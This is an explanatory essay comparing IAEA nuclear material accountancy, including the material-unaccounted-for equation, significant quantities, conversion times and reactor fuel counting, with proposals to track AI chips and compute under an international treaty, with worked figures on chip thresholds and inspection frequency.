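# IAEA Material Accountancy as a Model for Accounting for AI Compute

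## How nuclear material is accounted for, and what is proposed for AI chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that has promoted the civil use of nuclear energy, and guarded against its military use, since 1957. Among other things, it checks that states do not turn the uranium and plutonium in their power and research programs into weapons. It does this largely through bookkeeping. The operator of each nuclear plant records how much material it holds, receives and sends away, and inspectors compare these records with what they find on the site. In recent years, several researchers have proposed keeping similar records of the computer chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The nuclear system has been in practice for half a century, while the idea of an international system for chips exists only in a handful of papers.

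### What a safeguards agreement covers

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA verify this through technical measures it calls "safeguards". Each of these states must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, for which the IAEA published a model (INFCIRC/153) in 1972. The agreement covers uranium, plutonium and thorium in all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere.

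The usual reason for tracking these materials rather than, say, detonators is that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and the material is rare and radioactive, which makes it unusually easy to track (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA defines as uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235. Uranium at or above 20 percent is high-enriched and counts as directly usable in a weapon. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel as the uranium absorbs neutrons, and is separated out by a chemical process called reprocessing. A country with a civil nuclear industry may therefore legally hold most of what a weapons program would need.

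The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) is explicit that the agreement covers all material subject to it, whether or not the state declares it, so a state that hides a kilogram of plutonium is in breach even if its records of declared material are perfect. Accounting begins only after mining, however, and a state may withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor, under a special arrangement with the agency. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no comprehensive agreement. They offer some or all of their civil facilities, and the IAEA chooses among them. This matters for applying the system to AI because the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are, have never accepted for themselves the arrangement that serves as the model.

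The IAEA counted 191 states with some type of safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

For a state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA pursues three objectives:

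- to detect any diversion of declared nuclear material at declared facilities;
- to detect any undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at declared facilities;
- to detect any undeclared nuclear material or activities in the state as a whole.

Material accountancy means keeping records of nuclear material and checking them against measured or counted stock. It is mainly used to detect diversion and is less effective against undeclared production. For example, an operator could put unrecorded uranium into a declared reactor, leave it there until plutonium forms, and then remove it. The accounts would still balance because no recorded item had moved. To detect this, inspectors need cameras, seals and design information verification, which means checking on site that a facility is built and run according to its declared design. Accountancy can do almost nothing to detect a secret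 facility with its own secret supply of uranium, because material that was never recorded cannot show up as missing.

Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a militarily significant amount of nuclear material from a facility under a comprehensive agreement, though Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. However, the system repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities. The absence of known diversion attempts probably reflects both deterrence and the use of secret sites by states that wanted to cheat. After the discoveries in Iraq in the early 1990s, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to places that a state has not declared. The agency can draw its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, only if the country has such a protocol. According to an EU statement on the agency's safeguards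 report for 2025, 75 states had that conclusion and another 63 were still being evaluated.

### One accounting cycle

INFCIRC/153 calls accountancy a measure "of fundamental importance" and treats containment and surveillance (seals and cameras) as important complements to it. Accounts are kept by material balance area, which is an area inside or outside a facility where one can measure the material in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the stock inside. It may be a whole reactor or one section of a factory. When the IAEA draws the boundaries, it considers how accurately it can calculate the material balance. A state may also ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without studying the step itself. Owners of AI data centers would presumably want a similar arrangement.

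Material within an area is in either item or bulk form. Items are individually identifiable units, such as a fuel assembly or a numbered drum, and inspectors can count them. Bulk material is loose powder, liquid or gas, or a large number of small pieces, such as fuel pellets, that are not individually identified. Inspectors have to weigh, sample and analyse it.

The cycle starts with an opening physical inventory, in which the operator counts or measures everything in the area on a given date. The operator then records each increase in a ledger, including material received from elsewhere, imports, and plutonium produced in a reactor. The operator also records decreases, including shipments, material used up in a reactor, and waste measured before disposal. The book inventory, the amount that should be there, is the opening stock plus the increases minus the decreases. At the end of the period,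 commonly about a year, the operator takes a new physical inventory and lists everything found.

IAEA inspectors arrive during this stocktaking or soon after it. They update the book inventory from the facility's records and supporting papers, such as shipping documents, and compare the records with the reports that the state has sent to the IAEA. Every state under such an agreement must run its own accounting system. The inspectors then verify the stock itself. Much of this work is simple, such as counting items, reading serial numbers and tipping cans to feel their weight. They also use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories, in case someone has removed a little material from many cans or replaced real material with a dummy.

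What remains is a subtraction. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the book inventory minus the physical inventory:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X is the sum of increases, Y is the sum of decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end.

A store of fuel assemblies that starts the year with 100, receives 20 and ships 30 should have 90 on its books. If inspectors count 90, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. If they count 89, MUF is one, and somebody has to find out whether a clerk made a mistake or an assembly is missing. In an area that holds only countable items, any MUF other than zero calls for an investigation.

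Now take a plant that handles plutonium powder. It opens with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. The books show 110 kg and the measurements come to 109.5 kg, so that

MUF = (100 + 50 − 40) − 109.5 = 0.5 kg.

A difference of half a kilogram can arise without anyone taking material, because every measurement has some error and powder lodges in equipment. The agency therefore expects a nonzero MUF at such a plant and tests whether measurement error can explain it. MUF may even be negative, an apparent gain. The closing inventory then becomes the opening inventory of the next period.

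The equation can balance even when material is missing. Suppose the operator of the plutonium plant removes 5 kg and records the year's shipments as 45 kg instead of 40. Ignoring measurement error, the books then show 105 kg, the stock is 105 kg, and MUF is zero. A zero balance proves only that the books agree with the stock, so inspectors have to verify the entries as well as the remainder, for instance by comparing what one facility reports having shipped with what another measured on arrival. The IAEA lists other ways of hiding a diversion, including dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from a neighbouring facility for the days of an inspection. A data centre operator could similarly fill racks with dead chips or truck in borrowed ones the night before an audit.

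Finally, the agency produces a statement for each material balance area, giving the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) over the period and the limits of accuracy of that figure. It needs access to do this. According to IAEA (2026), a June 2026 report on Iran, the agency warned Iran that January that without declarations, reports and the access to check them, it would be unable to conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Iran answered that attacks and continuing threats prevented normal safeguards. The agency could no longer complete its accounts, though it had not found a diversion in them.

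### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors cannot track every gram of nuclear material, so INFCIRC/153 sets the objective as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities". The IAEA has quantified both terms. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for unavoidable processing losses, so it differs from a critical mass, the minimum amount that sustains a chain reaction. Conversion time is the estimated time needed to turn a given form of material into the metal components of a weapon. The table gives the IAEA's figures for both measures for the main materials.

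| Material and form | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| High-enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Pure high-enriched uranium compounds | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
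| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The uranium figures count only the isotope uranium-235. At 4 percent enrichment, 75 kg of uranium-235 is contained in nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium. That is much harder to carry off than 8 kg of plutonium, and it would still need further enrichment.

The conversion times rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The IAEA assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. The estimates also leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on these conversion times. A timeliness goal is the longest interval allowed between checks if inspectors are to detect an abrupt diversion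 soon enough to matter. A yearly stocktaking may be enough to detect the gradual removal of small amounts, which the agency calls protracted diversion. It would come far too late if a state took 8 kg of plutonium metal at once and needed only ten days to convert it. For such material, inspectors also carry out interim verifications between stocktakings.

### Diversion and misuse

The example of the uranium slipped into a reactor shows why nuclear material accountants distinguish two kinds of cheating, diversion and misuse. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons or for unknown purposes. Because the definition includes unknown purposes, the agency does not have to prove that the aim was a bomb. Misuse is the undeclared production, processing or use of material at a declared facility.

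The meaning of "diversion" is not quite settled. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on disarmament and non-proliferation, defines it as the use of material for a purpose that the agreement forbids, with no mention of physical removal. Under that definition, much misuse would also be diversion. For AI chips, it is better to keep the two terms distinct. Here, diversion means removing declared chips from accounted-for places or holders, and misuse means using declared chips for a forbidden activity without removing them. The two require different evidence. An inspector who finds every chip in its rack has good reason to rule out diversion, but still does not know whether the chips have been misused.

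Material accounting is more likely to reveal secret plutonium production than a forbidden AI training run. Anyone who secretly makes plutonium in a declared reactor must eventually take it out of the building, whereas a training run produces a file that can be sent over a network while the chips stay where they are.

### Chips, chip-hours and capacity

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Because chips differ in performance, analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the performance of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Developers install thousands of chips in data centers, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections between chips. During training, a model learns from data. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that the chips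 perform. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2.

The number of FLOP a chip delivers depends on how long it runs. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible working rate for an H100, delivers about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At that rate, a training run of GPT-4's size takes about 14 million chip-hours, which is about 58 days on ten thousand chips or 29 days on twenty thousand. A limit on the size of training runs therefore implies a limit on the number of chips only if it also specifies how long the chips may run.

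One could therefore account for any of three things. Accounting for the chips themselves is the simplest, and it addresses diversion. Chips are items with serial numbers, and the MUF equation applies to them almost unchanged. The number of chips at the start, plus deliveries, minus shipments, scrapped units and the chips counted at the end, should equal zero.

Accounting for chip-hours, or compute accounting in the narrow sense, addresses misuse by comparing the compute that a set of chips delivered with the compute needed for the declared work. The nuclear parallel is looser here, because inspectors can still count unused plutonium at the next inventory but cannot go back and count idle chip-hours. The account therefore has to rely on records made at the time.

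The coarsest option is capacity, the most computation a data center could deliver, expressed in H100-equivalents or in megawatts of electric power. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which might be possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. An operation of that size would be hard to hide. But capacity is only an upper limit, and it doesn't show which chips are in the building or what they are doing.

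### Who proposed the transfer, and why

One reason to account for chips is that they are physical objects. The chips used to train a model can be counted, but nobody can yet inspect the model itself and certify to a rival government that it is harmless. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts nuclear verification, which rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, with AI systems, for which no comparable method can detect harmful outcomes in advance.

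Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law and policy, described an accounting system for AI chips in a short forum post, *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, with the aim of reducing existential risk from AI. Holders of regulated chips would declare to regulators, accurately and in real time, who has which uniquely numbered chip, and would face penalties for undeclared or unauthorised transfers. The post asks readers for precedents and lists fissile material as one possibility, along with firearms, cars, real estate and some financial instruments. A land registry may be a closer model for simply recording who owns what.

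Baker worked out the nuclear version in detail for a different purpose, to find out whether states could verify a treaty that sets rules for training large models. In an appendix, Baker imagines that states report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, along with the machines that make them. Data-center-quality chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, storage, destruction facilities or time-limited transit. Inspectors would name a random sample of identifiers at a site, the operator would present those chips, and the inspectors would check them. The appendix also covers cameras, monitored factory exits and searches for hidden server rooms. The scenario is meant to show that most of the methods have successful precedents in arms control, and Baker says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion. Baker describes verified chip accounts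 as helpful but not sufficient for verifying an agreement on AI.

Belfield, by contrast, recommends a scheme to assure governments that nobody is carrying out a secret or unsafe training run at the frontier. An International AI Agency would monitor national regulation, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. The agreement would begin with unique identifiers and a registry, then add a chain of custody and random audits. Within countries, auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centers, so the scheme would account for chip-hours as well as chips. Much of Belfield's optimism comes from how few manufacturers the chip supply chain has. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.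 The scheme assumes, as Belfield grants, that frontier AI will continue to need enormous concentrations of computing power.

Others use the phrase "IAEA for AI" more loosely. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, found that it usually refers to a body that would set and monitor safety standards and spread the benefits of AI, and that only some versions include tracking chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. Tracking is central to the version Brundage describes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written in 2025 during the bombing of Iran. The agency would know where the biggest data centers are and inspect them to check that no chips are going missing. It would also audit the models there against shared minimum safety and security standards, to reassure competitors that the others have not abandoned all caution.

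Brundage thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, but expects the difficulty to rise steeply with the number of sites. Tracking the ten largest data centers may be very feasible, while tracking the top hundred may be much harder and the top thousand harder still. Accurate accounting would also not settle how to respond to a state that breaks the rules. Brundage points out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings on Iran, yet the country was still bombed.

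## How many chips matter and how quickly, in a 2025 draft treaty

The IAEA's approach to plutonium metal rests on two numbers, a significant quantity of 8 kg and a conversion time of seven to ten days. An inspectorate for AI chips would need a similar pair. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains enough figures to work one out. The team is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and fears that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

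### Four limits and the reasons for them

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report it in advance, give inspectors access to the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training (training a model further after its initial training) and to any further training of models that existed before the treaty. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or linked by a fast network, must keep them in a declared and monitored facility.

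Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they use training compute as a stand-in because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the threshold for the ban slightly below the compute used to train some strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They did not expect models below the threshold to be dangerous with the algorithms of that time, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

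The lower threshold was set at 10²² FLOP for more practical reasons. Models trained with that much compute had so far appeared harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to use that much by accident. Monitoring the runs between the two thresholds would also let the coalition see how much algorithms were improving despite the treaty. The post-training limit deals with the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so a treaty cannot recall them, but it can forbid large modifications to them.

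The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. Sixteen H100s are too slow for a practical run at the forbidden scale, and they cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, though they say 8 might prove necessary. The draft also caps the memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, which makes it harder to split a large run among many small groups of chips.

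All of these figures are the authors' best guesses, and they say so.

### From a training limit to a number of chips

The closest thing to a significant quantity in the draft is 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount of training beyond which its authors are no longer willing to assume that a model is safe. An inspector would have to look for missing chips, and any number of chips will eventually perform 10²⁴ operations, so the number that matters depends on how long they run. A 4 kg stock of plutonium is still 4 kg after a year, whereas 500 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two months.

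The counterpart of conversion time is therefore a division:

days = threshold ÷ (chips × useful FLOP per chip per day)

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, that is, on numbers stored in 16 bits. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. At a utilisation of 40 percent, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. For 1,000 chips and the 10²⁴ limit, this gives

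10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29 days.

The table applies the same formula to other cases, including a more permissive limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

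These times depend on the assumed precision and utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit precision, at which an H100 works about twice as fast as at 16-bit, and 50 percent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Their 16 chips reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, and 1,000 chips would need only 12 days for a forbidden run. Lower precision speeds up a run but does not help a developer stay under the limit, because the draft counts the equivalent 16-bit operations or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher. The formula also assumes that ten times as many chips do ten times the work, although large clusters lose some time to communication.

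Like the IAEA's conversion times, these figures assume that a cheater has prepared everything, with the chips already in racks with power and cooling and the training code working. Diverted chips would take longer in practice because somebody has to move and install them. That delay doesn't apply to misuse, since the chips are already running in a data center built for them.

Once a period is chosen, the formula can be solved for a significant quantity of chips. About 960 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, 320 in three months and 80 in a year. At a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the numbers are about 96,000, 32,000 and 8,000. The 16 chips in the draft are well below all of these, and resemble the small amounts of nuclear material that a state may ask the IAEA to exempt from safeguards.

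The choice of limit therefore determines how exact the accounts must be. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A loss of 960 H100-equivalents would be about 0.05 percent of that quarter's shipments, whereas 96,000 would be nearly 5 percent. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be far easier to police, but it would permit almost everything the draft is meant to stop. It might suit a treaty that only required oversight of the largest runs.

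### How often inspectors would have to come

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives a timeliness goal of one month for unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium, which needs no further enrichment or irradiation before it can go into a weapon. The goal is three months for direct-use material in irradiated fuel and one year for indirect-use material, such as low-enriched uranium. The glossary links these goals only approximately to conversion times, and the one-month goal is longer than the seven to ten days needed to convert plutonium metal.

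The agency has since made its planning more flexible. It now writes a separate safeguards approach for each state, starting from the technically plausible ways that state could obtain material for a weapon. For each step, it sets a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period, and then chooses how often to inspect. Conversion time still matters, but the chapter on safeguards concepts in the IAEA's 2022 glossary no longer lists the three fixed goals. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), from the Washington research institute FDD, notes that internal guidelines still required minimum quantity and timeliness goals, although the agency's annual implementation report had stopped showing whether inspectors met them. In 2000, when the report still showed this, inspectors fully met the timeliness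 goals for direct-use material at 85 percent of the facilities that held it.

For chips, a monthly inspection matches a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP only at sites with fewer than about 1,000 H100s. Even there it leaves no time to react. An inspection is useful if governments can still stop the run after the alarm, so the longest acceptable interval is

inspection interval = conversion time − time needed to confirm the alarm and respond.

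If confirmation and response take two weeks, inspectors would have to visit a site with 1,000 chips about every two weeks. At a site with 10,000 chips, the run would finish in three days, before inspectors could confirm and respond to it, however often they visited. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and the same two-week delay, inspectors could visit the site with 10,000 chips every nine months and one with 100,000 chips every two weeks.

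Surprise visits help less than one might expect, because they must be frequent to catch short runs. Suppose inspectors come on randomly chosen days and can recognise a forbidden run only while it is in progress. The IAEA treats a 90 percent chance of detection as high. To have that chance of catching a 29-day run, inspectors would need to visit on about 8 percent of days, or once every 13 days on average. To catch a three-day run, they would need to visit on more than half of all days, so it might make as much sense to station them there permanently.

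Scher and colleagues reach a similar answer. Their draft requires continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared facilities, with inspectors, cameras or measurements of power and network traffic. Governments would update their registers of chips only every 90 days. A register alone could not stop somebody who removed 320 chips the day after an update, since they would finish a forbidden run before the next one. It would have to be combined with seals or cameras that show the removal at once. Periodic stocktaking can still establish who has which chips, but the intervals of months and years used in nuclear accountancy are too long for checking what a large data center does with them.

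### How the threshold ages

The significant quantities in the IAEA's glossary are identical in the 2001 and 2022 editions. The agency used some judgment in choosing these figures, but the amount of material needed for a bomb depends on physical properties, such as those of plutonium, that do not change. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls whenever researchers find a better way to train models. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for faster chips but not for better training methods.

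Researchers disagree about how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a direct way to measure this, which is to find the first model that reached that capability and then look for later models that matched it with less training compute. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a much higher estimate, though a commenter there offers several reasons to think it is too high.

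At threefold progress, the table shows how much compute would produce the capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began.

| Years after the start | Equivalent training run | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 days | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 days | 6½ months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 1 day | 67 days |
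| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9 hours | 22 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, a developer could train such a model with less than 10²² FLOP, where the draft requires neither a report nor an inspection. This would take between six and seven years with twofold annual progress, about two and a half years with sixfold progress, and just over one year with sixtyfold progress. To keep the same protection, the coalition would also have to shrink the permitted cluster. With threefold annual progress, the limit would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

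One reason to distrust such a smooth decline is that algorithmic progress comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 compute levels, to a single change, the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A treaty body that adjusted its limits every year could find them years out of date after one discovery.

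The second reason is more favourable to the treaty. Many improvements work better at large scale, and some give no benefit at all in small runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years (about 2.7 times a year) with a possible gain of only 20-fold (about 1.35 times a year) for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. If small clusters benefit less, a limit on their size stays useful for longer than the table suggests. But 16 H100s perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in less than two seconds, so the result doesn't establish how quickly compute requirements are falling for the runs that matter here. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, models whether AI progress could be self-reinforcing, and the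 rate of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty in its results. A treaty body would have to set its limits using the same poor data on efficiency gains.

A much-quoted figure from the research group Epoch AI measures how fast finished models get cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The rate ranges from 7- to 10-fold on games to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics, and it is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower rate, 5- to 10-fold. Neither rate belongs in the formula for a training run, because both measure the price of using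 a finished model, which also depends on hardware costs and competition between sellers.

The draft treaty has two remedies for outdated thresholds. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change them immediately for 30 days, after which the change would stand only if the United States and China both agreed. More drastically, the treaty would ban research that makes frontier AI more efficient. Scher and colleagues regard this ban as regrettable but unavoidable, because better algorithms can advance capabilities even if compute stays fixed. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services would help enforce it. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

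The chip accounts would stay meaningful only if a second system, aimed at people and ideas, also worked. This is a large addition to the nuclear model, because IAEA accountancy does not depend on stopping physicists from learning how to make a bomb with less plutonium.

### If running models is the danger

All of this assumes that the dangerous step is training. Suppose instead that a model capable of serious harm already exists, and that the danger comes from running very many copies of it. For a cheat who has the model's file, the equivalent of conversion time is then only the time it takes to copy the file and set up the software to run it.

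The significant quantity also changes. Training can be done with fewer chips over a longer time, since a hundred chips do in ten months what a thousand do in one. But the number of copies that can run at once depends on how many chips are available at that moment, which makes the quantity a stock again, more like plutonium. A limit on the capacity of unmonitored data centers would then be more relevant than a limit on FLOP.

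Finding the right number would still be hard. The same chips can run many copies of a small model or few copies of a large one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an Epoch AI estimate that the world could soon run nearly 2 billion AI agents at the upper bound, but only if they all use cheap models. The unit of account is also less suitable, because running a model depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on operations per second. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. A register that converted every chip to H100 equivalents by arithmetic speed would have missed much of that growth.

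This number would also become outdated. If the price decline that Roodman and Bye measured came entirely from needing fewer chips, work that took 1,000 chips would take 77 a year later and six the year after. This is an extreme case, because some of the decline has other causes, but the number of chips needed would still fall, as it does for training.

Scher and colleagues accept that their draft does not cover a situation in which a model that could cause a catastrophe already exists. Governments would then have to control both training and use, they write, and controls on use would be more invasive. A ban on large training runs leaves a company free to serve its customers with existing models, but if some uses of those models are forbidden, inspectors need to know what the customers are doing with them.

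### Does the nuclear comparison fit at all?

One general objection is that governments agree about the danger of nuclear weapons but not about the danger of AI. Atomic bombs had been used in the Second World War, so the threat was obvious before the IAEA existed. Wasil contrasts this with AI, where credible experts are very worried but still debate whether, when and how a global threat would arise. Without such agreement, the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP looks arbitrary, unlike the figure of 8 kg of plutonium.

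Scher and colleagues reply with examples of treaties whose limits were negotiated. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, though nobody thought a 151-kiloton test was a different kind of event. A number can be useful because it is easy to check and spares the parties an argument about what counts as "large". This is a good defence of having a threshold, but a weaker defence of a significant quantity, which inspectors also need for judging how alarmed to be when something is missing. If 300 H100s disappear, the coalition can infer from a negotiated limit that somebody could break the treaty within about three months, but not whether the resulting model would be dangerous.

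Another objection is that AI chips have too many ordinary uses. Nuclear material is dual-use as well, but ordinary reactor fuel would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. AI chips have no comparable physical barrier, since the same H100 can answer customers' questions and train a model. The draft tries to create a barrier by allowing the coalition to restrict the speed of the connections between chips, so that they can run existing models but not easily train large ones. This would restore some of the delay that inspectors of low-enriched uranium have, as long as nobody could secretly remove the restriction.

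A more basic worry is that AI may stop depending on large numbers of specialized chips. Scher and colleagues concede that other approaches to AI could use far less compute, and that their treaty would fail if one of these approaches succeeded. Their case rests on the fact that frontier training currently needs thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers. That is a reasonable basis for starting to count chips now, but a weak one for assuming that a given number of chips will still indicate the same AI capability in 2040.

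The last objection, a political one, is that compliance with international agreements rises and falls. Wasil's example is the nuclear deal with Iran, which took effect in 2016 and which the United States left two years later. Wasil answers that an AI agreement only has to last long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced systems safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. Even 10 years is a very long time for a fixed compute threshold. If researchers kept making training three times as efficient every year, a capability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ after 10 years, or half a day on a single H100.

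## Counting items inside a boundary at a power reactor and at an AI data center

Inspectors need a bounded area and a routine for counting, whatever number of missing chips a treaty treats as significant. The IAEA has practised this most at light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. All the nuclear material there comes in large, numbered pieces, so it is the easiest nuclear material to count and, at first sight, the most similar to a building full of chips.

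### How inspectors count fuel at a reactor

A light-water reactor runs on fuel assemblies, which are bundles of sealed metal rods, about four metres long, filled with pellets of uranium oxide. Operators rarely open the assemblies, so inspectors can check the uranium content at the factory that makes them and count the assemblies at the reactor.

IAEA (1985), a booklet on safeguards at each type of nuclear plant, treats the whole reactor site as one material balance area. Within the area, the agency chooses key measurement points, where somebody can measure the stock or flow of material. The stock is in the fresh-fuel store, the reactor core and the pond where spent fuel cools. In a 2014 guide for reactor designers, the IAEA adds four points for flows. Two are on the outer boundary, where fresh fuel arrives and spent fuel leaves, and two are inside, where fuel enters and leaves the core.

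Each fuel assembly has an engraved serial number. Inspectors compare these numbers with the operator's list and test a sample of fresh assemblies with a radiation detector, in case some are dummies. They trust the serial number only if the assembly is hard to take apart. If an operator could swap individual rods, the agency applies more detailed accounting. Spent fuel is too radioactive to handle, but it makes the surrounding water glow blue. An inspector on a bridge above the pond can use a viewing device to check whether each assembly glows as irradiated fuel should.

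The yearly routine follows the refuelling schedule. Every 12 to 18 months, the operator shuts the reactor down for about six weeks, opens the vessel and replaces between a fifth and a third of the fuel. Inspectors verify the stock after the new fuel is in and before the vessel closes, because they cannot see the core at any other time. They then put a seal on the shield above the vessel and do not have to count the core again as long as the seal is intact. Cameras monitor the spent fuel pond, which fuel can leave only in a large, heavy container. In 1985 this work took 14 to 16 inspector-days a year at a typical reactor, although the agency was entitled to 50.

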